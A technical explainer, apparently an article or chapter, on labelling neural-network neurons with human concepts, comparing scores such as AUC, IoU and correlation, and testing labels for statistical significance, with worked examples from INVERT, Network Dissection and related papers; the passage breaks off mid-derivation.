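# Labelling neural network representations with human concepts and testing the labels against chance

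## What it means to label a neuron with a concept

Neuron labelling, also known as neuron identification, is a set of methods for attaching human-readable descriptions to the internal parts of a neural network. It is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "carton", by computing thousands or millions of intermediate numbers. Each neuron produces one of these numbers, its activation, for every input. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are good, but nobody assigns meanings to the neurons, so researchers try to find meanings afterwards. They show the network many examples whose contents people have already described, record how strongly a neuron responds to each one, and look for the description that best fits the pattern of responses.

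### Representations, concepts and labels

The definitions here follow INVERT (Inverse Recognition), a labelling method that Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*.

A *neural representation* is any function $f: \mathbb{D} \to \mathbb{R}$ inside a network that turns each input in $\mathbb{D}$, the set of possible inputs, into one number. A single neuron is the simplest case. Some neurons in image models output a grid of numbers, one for each region of the picture, and taking the grid's average or maximum makes them fit the definition. Other examples are a direction, which is a weighted sum of several neurons, and a feature of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many features, few of them active at once).

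The breadth is useful because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, gives this as the reason the field has moved towards directions and other features. However, Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, points out that reading neurons directly avoids placing a second trained model between the researcher and the network, and that it lets researchers label the network's own neurons, which they can remove to see what they do. The choice makes little formal difference to labelling, which only requires something that yields one number per input.

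A *concept* is a yes-or-no property of inputs, $c: \mathbb{D} \to \{0,1\}$. The concept "dog" returns 1 for pictures that contain a dog and 0 for all others. In practice, human annotators supply these values, so a concept is a column of ones and zeros. The calculation uses nothing else that people know about dogs.

The *probing dataset* is the collection of annotated examples that researchers use to record activations and choose labels. It can differ from the network's training data. For most of their experiments, Bykov and colleagues used the ImageNet 2012 validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 non-overlapping classes of 50 images each. They added 473 broader categories, such as "motor vehicle", from the lexical database WordNet, for a total of 1,473 candidate labels.

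A *label*, finally, is the candidate concept that scores highest:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \mathrm{sim}(f, c; D_{\text{probe}})$$

Here $C$ is the list of candidates, $D_{\text{probe}}$ is the probing dataset, and sim is a score for how well the ones and zeros of the concept match the activations. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) showed that seemingly different methods fit this formula and differ mainly in the score they use. Changing the list of candidates, the set of pictures or the score can change a neuron's label even if the network stays the same.

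### Six animal pictures

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a toy example of choosing between candidate labels for a neuron. The probing dataset has six pictures: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey and flamingo. The neuron is active only on the first three. Each of four candidate concepts is scored by intersection over union (IoU): the number of pictures where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

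| Candidate | True of pictures | Active pictures it covers | Its own pictures that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| cat | 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1 to 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

"Pet" is the best label. "Dog" is too narrow because it doesn't cover the cat, and "animal" is too broad because it also covers the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate the neuron. People usually guess informally what a neuron does by looking only at the pictures that activate it, but that wouldn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because both fit all three pictures. Checking only whether a concept's own pictures activate the neuron wouldn't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". IoU penalises labels for being too narrow or too broad, and other scores weigh these two errors differently.

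If "pet" is removed from the list of candidates, the label becomes "dog", with a fairly high score of 0.67. The neuron hasn't changed, and the result gives no sign that a better label was missing. A method that could join concepts with OR would find "dog OR cat" and score 1 again. In *Network Dissection*, the paper that began this line of work, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that a unit will score badly if the concept it matches is absent from the dataset.

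The opposite problem arises when two concepts have the same column of ones and zeros. If the dogs and the cat had been indoors and the other animals outdoors, "indoor scene" would have the same column as "pet" and the same perfect score. No similarity score could separate the two concepts on these six pictures. Telling them apart would require new pictures, such as one of a dog on a beach.

### What labels are for, and what they claim

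Labels can be used to audit a model, which means checking whether it relies on cues it should ignore. Researchers already knew that image classifiers trained on ImageNet react to watermarks in Chinese script, so Bykov and colleagues tested whether INVERT could find a neuron responsible. Using the ordinary validation set, INVERT labelled neuron 154 in a late layer of ResNet18, a widely used classifier, "African chameleon". They then added 100 pictures to the probing dataset, 50 with random Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and ran the method again. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher activation than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) As with "dog" in the toy case, INVERT had first chosen "African chameleon" because it was the best match on a list that didn't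 include the right concept.

Labels also help show how a model reaches a decision. In ResNet18, the neurons of that late layer feed directly into the class scores, each with its own weight. Bykov and colleagues found that the three most heavily weighted neurons for the class "carton" include one labelled "box" and neuron 154. The model's evidence for a carton is therefore partly the box and partly the Chinese text, a flaw that is hard to see from its outputs alone. When the researchers traced the decision for one photograph of a carton, the "box" neuron picked out the box and neuron 154 picked out only the watermark.

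A wrong label can do harm in the same settings. Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its makers believe that a certain neuron represents lung opacity, but it actually responds to markings particular to one hospital. A clinician who believed that label would trust the model more than one who had no label.

A label describes what activates a neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of such an explanation as approximating the function from input to activation, which determines which inputs make the neuron respond strongly and which do not. A label gives no information about the separate function from the neuron's activation to the network's output. In the carton example, that information came from the weights.

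The inputs that activate a feature can suggest a different concept from the feature's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it made the model's text drift towards war. The feature therefore seems to promote expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither its inputs nor its effect would suggest alone. Across the models examined, descriptions drawn from activating inputs were generally better at predicting what activates a feature and worse at predicting its effect on the text, often by a wide margin. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* requires anyone who ties a feature to a concept to show, even when the similarity score is high,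 that raising or suppressing the feature changes the model's behaviour in ways connected with that concept.

### From Network Dissection to formal guarantees

In Network Dissection (2017), Bau and colleagues compared the units of image classifiers with 1,197 visual concepts. To do this they assembled Broden, a collection of images in which annotators had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. They labelled each unit with the concept that had the highest IoU, and counted the unit as a detector if that IoU exceeded 0.04, far below the perfect match in the toy case.

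A single concept is a poor description of a neuron that responds to several things. In 2020, Mu and Andreas's *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* instead labelled units with logical formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Network Dissection had labelled one unit in a scene classifier "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts reached 0.17. It included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places but excluded football fields, and the unit responds to sports grounds in general. Across all 512 units in the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Mu and Andreas also read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% combined at least some unrelated things.

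Average IoU scores below 0.1 leave doubt about whether the labels mean anything, which Bykov and colleagues gave as a reason for adding a test of statistical significance to INVERT in 2023. They kept the logical formulas but replaced IoU with AUC, which requires only a record of whether each image contains the concept, not an outline of every object.

Work in 2025 examined the labelling methods themselves. Oikarinen and colleagues wrote the evaluation procedures of 19 earlier studies in one notation and found that most of the scores in use fail at least one of two simple sanity checks. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built the first algorithm guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU within the usual limits on its form. They used it to show that, when concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the formulas from the older search were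 not the best available. Yan and colleagues derived bounds on how much a score measured on a probing dataset can differ from the score over all the inputs the dataset represents.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) and *ConceptTracer* (2026) both define what "chance" means for a match between a neuron and a concept. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) limits the probability of even one false finding across the many groups of units in a layer. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026), a study of image models for agriculture, requires a label to pass a significance test on images kept out of the search and to show a reasonably large gap between activations with and without the concept. Wilam interprets a set of neurons only if their measured response to a concept exceeds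 the 95th percentile of what shuffled labels produce.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and false positives

Each of these tests starts with a *null hypothesis*, a precise statement of what it would mean for the neuron and the concept to be unrelated. In *ConceptTracer*, the null hypothesis is that the activations and the concept annotations are independent, so knowing whether a picture shows a dog doesn't help predict the neuron's response. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value means that a score this high would rarely occur by chance alone. It is not the probability that the label is wrong or that the null hypothesis is true.

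The neuron is active on three of the six pictures. There are 20 ways to choose three pictures from six, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. Only one of them matches "pet" perfectly, so the p-value for "pet" is 1/20, or 0.05. Four of the 20 include both dogs, so the p-value for "dog" is 0.2. Ten include the cat, so the p-value for "cat" is 0.5. "Animal" is true of every picture, so it scores the same whichever three are chosen, and its p-value is 1.

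A *false positive* is a result that passes the test although the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers often call a p-value of 0.05 or less significant, which means accepting a false positive in about one of every 20 tests where the null hypothesis is true. That rate holds for a concept chosen before looking at the activations. But the researcher might instead have tried ten concepts, each true of a different set of three pictures, and reported whichever fitted best. A neuron firing at random would then match one of them perfectly half the time, and that concept's p-value would still be 0.05.

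A neuron's label is the best match from a search over many concepts, so it can have a low p-value by chance. For one neuron of a vision transformer, Bykov and colleagues compared a deliberately poor label, with a p-value of 0.35, with labels chosen by INVERT, which all had p-values below 0.005. But INVERT does not correct for the number of concepts tried, which was 1,473. A neuron unrelated to all of them should still get a p-value below 0.005 on about seven, and the search would pick the best. The true p-values may be far smaller than 0.005, in which case the labels are safe, but knowing only that they are below 0.005 is not enough to tell.

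A label can be statistically significant and still describe a neuron poorly. "African chameleon" was significant for neuron 154 by INVERT's test, but the neuron was better described as a detector of Chinese text. We therefore need to check whether a label could have been selected by chance and, if not, whether it is a good description of what the neuron responds to.

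## Preparing the activations and the concept labels

To score how well a neuron matches a concept, researchers need two columns of numbers with one entry per example. The first holds the neuron's activations, and the second marks whether the concept is present with a one or a zero. Researchers make several choices in preparing each column, and any of them can change which label scores highest.

### Turning an activation map into one number

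A neuron, or channel, in a convolutional layer applies the same small filter across an image and produces a map of activations, for instance on a 7 by 7 grid. *Pooling* reduces the map to one number. Average pooling takes the mean of the 49 values, and max pooling takes the largest.

Suppose a channel responds to text. In one photograph, a small watermark produces an activation of 9.8 at one position and 0 at the others. In a second photograph, a faint texture produces 0.2 everywhere. Both averages are 0.2, but the maxima are 9.8 and 0.2. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022), which describes a way of finding concepts in whole layers, explains that the maximum reflects the peak strength of a feature and the average reflects its amount.

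INVERT uses the average by default. This suits the late layer of ResNet18 that contains neuron 154, because the network averages each map there and uses only the averages to compute the class scores. In earlier layers, the network passes on the whole map, and the average is only the researcher's summary of it.

For networks that give every pixel a confidence score for each class, Bykov and colleagues used each class's highest score across the pixels. This suits a concept like "contains a dog" because a small dog counts as much as a large one. They tested this on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. In one such network, INVERT found the right class for 98.8% of these neurons using only a list of what each image contained. Network Dissection, which also used outlines of the objects, was right for 95.1%. In a second network, both methods were right for 95.2%. The outlines gave no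 advantage here, but output neurons are an easy case because training ties each one to a single named class.

Pooling is less suitable for colours, textures and parts of objects. Most photographs contain some blue, so a label for the whole image hardly helps to identify a neuron that responds to blue patches. It is better to keep the activation at each position and treat each pixel as an example, which requires a concept label for each pixel. For language models, the equivalent is to record one activation per token (a word or piece of a word) and label each token. Neighbouring pixels and tokens tend to be alike, so a million of them provide much less evidence than a million separate images.

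### What the top 0.5% leaves out

Network Dissection keeps the positions but simplifies the activations. Bau and colleagues collected a unit's activations $a_k$ at every position in every image and found the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

They then enlarged each map to the size of the image, marked every pixel at or above the threshold as active, and compared the active area with the area annotators had outlined for each concept.

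The threshold discards nearly all of a neuron's activations. With 50,000 images and a 7-by-7 map, it keeps 12,250 of 2.45 million. Even if each of those came from a different image, about three quarters of the images would have no position above the threshold. The threshold also makes every neuron count as active equally often. If sky fills 5% of all pixels, a neuron that responds only to sky counts as active on just 0.5% of all pixels, so its IoU with "sky" cannot exceed 0.1.

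La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argued that the top 0.5% of activations gives only a partial view of a neuron. When they lowered the threshold, the labels changed, and some kinds of concept became more common and others less common. They instead sorted a neuron's non-zero activations into several ranges, from weakest to strongest, and labelled each range separately. AUC also avoids relying on a single threshold, because it depends only on how the activations rank. In tests on neurons with known concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores using the full activations did somewhat better overall than scores that first reduce them to active or inactive. They suggested that the reduction loses information and that no single threshold works well for all neurons.

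### Where the concept labels come from

The most direct way to get concept labels is to have people annotate images. Giving each image one class, as in ImageNet, takes the least work, but it makes each photograph a negative example for every other class, even if it also shows an object from one of those classes. Outlining concepts within an image gives more information but takes far more work, so few datasets include outlines, and some concepts in those datasets have few examples. In Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection, an object label has 491 images on average, a texture 140 and a scene 38.

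Human labels can also be wrong. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a version of Broden that others had repackaged as cropped images. When they inspected the concepts that their vision-language model recognised worst, they found that the annotations were wrong. They dropped 27 of the 170 concepts, including "clock", "mouth" and "faucet". The repackaging may have introduced the errors. Since they inspected only the worst performers, the labels for the remaining 143 concepts may also contain errors.

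WordNet's hierarchy of meanings provides extra labels with almost no extra work. It places each ImageNet class under broader categories, called hypernyms, and an image belongs to a hypernym if it belongs to any class beneath it. INVERT's 473 extra concepts come from this hierarchy. ImageNet has 118 dog breeds with 50 validation images each, so a hypernym covering all of them applies to 5,900 images, or 11.8% of the set, compared with 0.1% for one breed. Without the hypernym, a search would have to join the 118 breeds with OR. However, WordNet groups things by meaning, while a neuron may respond to things that look alike. WordNet also has gaps. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, could not use it to unite "cushion" and "pillow".

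Another neural network can also do the labelling. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP converts both images and text into vectors, and those of a matching pair point in similar directions. For image $i$ and word $j$, the label is the inner product of the two vectors:

$$P_{i,j} = I_i \cdot T_j$$

These pseudo-labels are graded, so they need either a cut-off or a score that accepts non-binary values. CLIP-Dissect requires only unlabelled images and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. It labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took over four hours. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers.

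A drawback of using a labelling model is that its errors carry over into the concept labels. Oikarinen and Weng caution that their method works well only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well, and they give astronomical images as a likely failure. Bykov and colleagues object to all such methods because they use one poorly understood model to explain another. It is also hard to distinguish things that often appear together, such as boats and water, using only the strongest activations. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) addresses this by also using images that activate the neuron only weakly but resemble the ones that activate it most. A vision-language model proposes candidate labels from the two sets, and a CLIP-based encoder helps to choose among them.

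La Rosa and Gilpin measured how much pseudo-labels can change the result. They used a segmentation model that assigns each pixel to one concept from any list the user writes, and compared its outlines with human ones on the same images. For 512 neurons of a scene classifier, they divided the activations into five ranges and labelled each range twice, once with each set of outlines. The average IoU scores were similar, at 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones in the strongest range. But in that range the two sets of labels shared only 56% of their concepts, compared with 82 to 91% in the three weakest ranges. Some differences were harmless, as when "CD player" became "video player", but others were mistakes, as when the segmentation model took vertical tanks for arcade machines. Similar average scores are therefore not enough to show that pseudo-labels can replace human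 ones, and someone has to check a sample of the pseudo-labels by eye, especially for the concepts assigned to neurons.

### A label can only come from the list

The method always returns the best candidate on the list, even when none of them fits, whatever the source of the annotations. Oikarinen and Weng showed how much the labels depend on the list by labelling the output neurons of a ResNet-50 several times, changing only the candidates. They measured how close each label was in meaning to the true class name, with 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.42 with Broden's concepts, 0.53 with 20,000 common words and 0.97 with ImageNet's class names.

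There is little warning when the right concept is missing. For example, the label for neuron 154 of ResNet18 changed from "African chameleon" to "Chinese text" (AUC 0.99) after Bykov and colleagues added 100 watermarked images. They made these images by overlaying random text on ordinary ImageNet photographs, Chinese on half and Latin on the rest.

The score for "African chameleon" can hardly have changed. If the 100 new images counted as negatives for that label, adding them to the existing 49,950 could change its AUC by at most 0.002. The label fitted about as well as before, but was replaced because another candidate fitted better.

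The Latin watermarks served to distinguish a response to Chinese script from a response to text of any kind. The AUC of 0.99 is not enough to show which response the neuron has. Only 50 of the more than 50,000 negatives for "Chinese text" had Latin text, so even a strong response to all of them would have lowered the AUC by no more than 0.001. "Chinese text" did score higher than "Latin text", but comparing the neuron's activations on the two sets of 50 would test the difference directly.

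Bykov and colleagues already suspected Chinese watermarks, so they knew what to add. Without such a suspicion, researchers usually look at the images that activate the neuron and ask which concepts the list lacks. La Rosa and Gilpin did this for a neuron labelled with "trade name" and similar concepts. It seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which were not on the list. They added these concepts, the segmentation model outlined them, and the new label included them and had a higher IoU. Adding a poor concept barely hurts the score, because the search won't select a concept that fits worse than the existing ones. But each round of additions is another search for a better match on the same images.

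The labels depend on the choice of images as well as the choice of words. The same researchers studied a network trained to identify bird species, but used images of everyday scenes because people had outlined the objects in them. The best-matching labels for the strongest activations included "pool table" and "car", with IoUs of 0.33 and 0.22. These scores are high for the field, yet the bird photographs used to train the network contained neither object. The labels describe how the network responds to unfamiliar pictures and help little in understanding how it identifies birds.

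### Merging two annotated datasets

Adding concepts often means combining datasets that different people annotated for different purposes. Suppose $D_1$ is labelled with concepts $C_1$ and $D_2$ with concepts $C_2$. Every image in the merged dataset $D_1 \cup D_2$ needs a value for every concept in $C_1 \cup C_2$, but nobody has checked the images in $D_1$ for the concepts in $C_2$, or the reverse. Bykov and colleagues fill these gaps with zeros when the two sets of concepts clearly don't overlap, as in their example of a dataset of flowers and one of celebrities' faces. Otherwise, someone has to do the extra labelling.

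Filling in zeros assumes that a concept nobody looked for is absent. If it is sometimes present, good labels lose points. Take 100 images labelled "dog" and 900 negatives, of which 100 contain dogs that nobody recorded. A neuron that responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else should have an AUC of 1. It gets about 0.94, because it can't rank the labelled dogs above the unrecorded ones:

$$\frac{800 \times 1 + 100 \times 0.5}{900} \approx 0.94$$

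The watermark experiment has the same weakness. Any ordinary ImageNet photograph that already had a Chinese watermark would count as an image without Chinese text. The AUC was 0.99, so there cannot have been enough such photographs to matter much.

Merging can also make bad labels look good. Suppose a neuron responds equally to every flower and never to a face. If half the negatives for "rose" are other flowers and half are faces, "rose" gets an AUC of 0.75, even though the neuron doesn't distinguish roses from tulips. Bykov and colleagues avoided this problem by putting their watermarks on photographs from ImageNet itself, so the new images differed from the old ones only in the added text.

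Bau and colleagues handled the gaps differently in Broden, which combines five datasets. They computed each concept's score only on images with at least one label from the same category, so an image annotated only for textures does not count against "cat". This removes many false zeros, but it still assumes that an image annotated for some objects was checked for all of them. Concepts from different categories are also scored on different sets of images, even though their scores are compared to choose a neuron's label.

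### Splitting the data

Before looking at any scores, researchers should divide the probing dataset into one part for choosing labels and another for testing them. A label chosen because it best fits one set of images will tend to fit that set better than it fits new ones. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating an explanation on different data from the data used to produce it.

For the ImageNet validation set, a simple split puts 25 images of each class in each part, so that both parts contain every concept. The watermarked images should be split the same way, with 25 of each script in each part. Pixels from one image, or tokens from one document, should stay in the same part, since near-copies in both would mean the parts were not independent. Every choice that could favour a label, including the pooling, the threshold and any concepts added after looking at the images, should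 be based only on the first part.

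## Scoring how well a concept matches the activations

A similarity score reduces the column of activations and the column of ones and zeros to a single number.

### Eight images scored by hand

Suppose a neuron has the following activations on eight images, three of which contain a dog.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
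| Contains a dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AUC compares every image that has the concept with every image that lacks it, and is the fraction of these pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation. Bykov and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{AUC}(f,c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\,c(x)=0}\ \sum_{y:\,c(y)=1} \mathbb{1}[f(x) < f(y)]}{N_0\,N_1}$$

where $N_1$ images have the concept, $N_0$ lack it, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. Here there are 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. The dog with activation 9 outranks all five images without dogs, the dog with 6 outranks four, and the dog with 3 outranks three. That makes 12 correct pairs out of 15, so the AUC is 0.80.

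This formula gives no credit for ties, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues count a tie as half a correct pair. The difference matters for sparse autoencoder features, which are zero on most inputs. If a feature is active on 60% of the images with a concept and 1% of those without it, about 40% of the pairs are ties at zero, so the AUC is about 0.80 with half credit and 0.60 without. Half credit is the better convention because it gives a feature that is always zero an AUC of 0.5, the value for chance, instead of 0.

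*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) rescales AUC into a feature's "selectivity", which is twice the distance between its AUC and 0.5. For the eight images, selectivity is 0.60. Selectivity is also high for a feature that is consistently *less* active when the concept is present.

Several other scores require a threshold for counting the neuron as active on an image. The following scores count it as active when its activation is 4 or more, which covers the top half of the images.

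| Score | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of active images that contain a dog | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Recall | Share of dog images on which the neuron is active | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| IoU | Images with both a dog and activity, divided by images with either | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 4/7 = 0.57 |

F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank candidate labels in the same order.

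Which measure is called "precision" and which "recall" depends on whether the neuron or the label is treated as the prediction. In the table, the neuron serves as a detector of dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will be active, which swaps the two names. The same three researchers used the table's names in their later paper on the reliability of neuron explanations, so anyone comparing results across papers has to check the formulas.

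Pearson correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, and needs no threshold. For a yes-or-no concept it simplifies to

$$r = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_0}{\sigma_a}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the average activations with and without the concept, $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of all the activations, and $p$ is the concept fraction. The dog images average 6 and the others 2.8, the standard deviation is 2.92 and $p$ is 3/8, so the correlation is 0.53.

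AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over a range of thresholds. When the neuron predicts the concept, one lowers the threshold past each dog in turn and averages the precision at those points. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, which average 0.76. The concept can also predict whether the neuron is active. With a yes-or-no concept, that curve has only two points, and its area on these images is 0.58. Reversing AUC in the same way gives 0.63.

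### What each score leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so it is resistant to a few extreme values. If the two highest activations were 90 and 70 instead of 9 and 7, the AUC would still be 0.80, and the scores that use a threshold wouldn't change either. The correlation would fall from 0.53 to 0.25, because those two images would dominate the calculation and one of them has no dog. But AUC also ignores the size of each activation, which the next layer of the network uses.

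IoU, precision, recall and F1 do not reflect differences in activation strength among the active images or among the inactive ones. They also change with the threshold. On the eight images, the IoU is 0.25 if the neuron counts as active on the top two images and 0.60 if it counts as active on the top five.

In Network Dissection, which compares pixels, IoU also requires a mask of the area each concept occupies:

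$$\mathrm{IoU}(f,c) = \frac{\sum_x |M_c(x) \cap G(x)|}{\sum_x |M_c(x) \cup G(x)|}$$

Here $M_c(x)$ is the concept's mask in image $x$ and $G(x)$ is the region where the neuron is active. Since the sums run over all images together, a picture with a large dog counts for more than one with a small dog.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises Network Dissection's cut-off for counting a unit as a detector, an IoU above 0.04, as surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues had already written that a different cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not their qualitative results. If the unit's active region and the concept's region are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means that each shares about 8% of its area with the other. Two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of all pixels would share only 0.5% of their area, for an IoU of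 0.0025. A unit at the cut-off therefore matches a concept of that size well above chance, but is still a poor detector of it.

Precision doesn't count images that have the concept but don't activate the neuron. Looking only at a neuron's most activating inputs amounts to measuring precision, so it can miss many such failures. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examined 1,347 language-model features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, and measured how reliably each one became active on new texts similar to those that had activated it. This sensitivity was 0.5 or lower for 82 features, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. Most features were more sensitive, but a high interpretability score did not guarantee it. Recall doesn't count images that activate the neuron but lack the concept, so a neuron that is active on every image has perfect recall for every concept.

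### A high AUC for a rare concept

An AUC of 0.99 sounds close to perfect. For a single ImageNet class, which has 50 positives among 50,000 images, it means that on average 1% of the 49,950 negatives outrank each positive, or about 500 images. If the positives have similar ranks, about 25 of them lie at or above the level of the middle one, together with those 500 negatives:

$$\frac{25}{25 + 500} \approx 0.05$$

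Only about one in twenty of the images at or above that level has the concept, so the concept is usually absent even when the neuron responds that strongly.

At the same AUC, a larger share of the top-ranked images contain the concept if the concept is common. ImageNet's validation set has 5,900 images of dogs. With an AUC of 0.99 for "dog", about 440 images without dogs rank above a typical dog image. About 2,950 dog images rank at least as high as the typical one, so 87% of the images at or above that rank contain dogs.

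AUC is also an average over the positives, so it doesn't show how their ranks are spread. A second neuron might rank 49 of its 50 positives above every negative and the last one in the middle of the list. Its AUC would also be 0.99, but its top 49 images would all have the concept. AUPRC, with the neuron predicting the concept, would be about 0.05 for the first neuron and 0.98 for the second. The label "Chinese text" for neuron 154 of ResNet18 has nearly the same counts and the same AUC, so it could fit either pattern.

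AUC is also poor at detecting that a label is too narrow when the concepts are rare. If a neuron responds equally to beagles and pugs and to nothing else, the label "beagle OR pug" has an AUC of 1. Under the label "beagle", the 50 pugs become negatives, and each beagle outranks about half of them. The other 49,900 negatives still rank below every beagle, so the AUC only falls to 0.9995. If the neuron responded even slightly more to every beagle than to any pug, both labels would have an AUC of 1.

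### Testing the scores with spoiled labels and known concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues built two tests of whether a score falls when a neuron's correct label is made too narrow or too broad, and applied them to 18 scores. The *Missing Labels Test* narrows the label by changing each 1 in the concept column to 0 with probability one half. The *Extra Labels Test* broadens it by changing randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s. The researchers rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

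The tests covered real neurons in eight settings, including output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, detectors of bird attributes, and output neurons of two GPT-2 language models. Passing also required success on simulated ideal neurons, which match a concept perfectly, with concept fractions from 0.499 down to 0.0001. A separate check replaced the random changes with real narrower and broader categories from WordNet and led to essentially the same conclusions.

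The second evaluation used neurons with known concepts, mostly output neurons, in ten settings. The researchers scored every neuron against every candidate label, pooled all the pairs, and checked whether the correct pairs had the highest scores. They measured this with AUPRC, where 1 means every correct pair outscored every incorrect one and guessing gives a value near 0.

The table gives average detection rates on real neurons and average results for known concepts. The labels "concept predicts neuron" and "neuron predicts concept" distinguish the two versions of a score.

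| Score | Missing labels detected | Extra labels detected | Verdict | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% | pass | 0.8765 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.45% | 99.26% | pass | 0.8666 |
| AUPRC, concept predicts neuron | 95.61% | 99.46% | pass | 0.8406 |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% | pass | 0.8140 |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% | pass | 0.8140 |
| Balanced accuracy, neuron predicts concept | 64.18% | 99.50% | fail | 0.8087 |
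| Recall | 45.73% | 99.81% | fail | 0.8039 |
| WPMI | 95.89% | 58.84% | borderline | 0.7999 |
| Balanced accuracy, concept predicts neuron | 98.65% | 53.67% | fail | 0.7979 |
| AUC, concept predicts neuron | 94.96% | 59.18% | fail | 0.7652 |
| AUC, neuron predicts concept (INVERT) | 52.81% | 99.99% | fail | 0.7569 |
| Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% | fail | 0.7215 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.81% | 99.34% | fail | 0.6952 |
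| AUPRC, neuron predicts concept | 99.15% | 95.58% | borderline | 0.6904 |
| Precision | 98.66% | 0.00% | fail | 0.6722 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.83% | 60.26% | fail | 0.6606 |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random sample | 80.04% | 59.81% | fail | 0.3418 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.05% | 49.21% | fail | 0.0853 |

Accuracy is the share of images on which activity and concept agree, and balanced accuracy averages this share over two groups, such as images with and without the concept. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) is higher when a concept is likely on active images and lower when the concept is common overall. A top-and-random sample takes half its inputs from the most activating ones and the rest at random. Cosine similarity is like Pearson correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first.

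Five scores pass: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. However, cosine similarity is sensitive to a constant shift in the activations. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of bird-attribute neurons, its result for known concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores did not change. The next layer can cancel such a shift, so it has no functional importance, and the researchers therefore recommend correlation instead.

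The paper calls INVERT's score "Inverse AUC" and uses "AUC" for the version in which the concept predicts the neuron. Inverse AUC detects extra labels in 99.99% of cases but missing labels in only 52.81%, so it favours labels that are too specific. AUC has the opposite weakness and favours labels that are too general.

The ideal neurons show why. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the images with a concept, whose fraction is $\gamma$. When half the labels go missing, those images become negatives that tie with the remaining positives, and INVERT's AUC falls from 1 by

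$$\frac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)}$$

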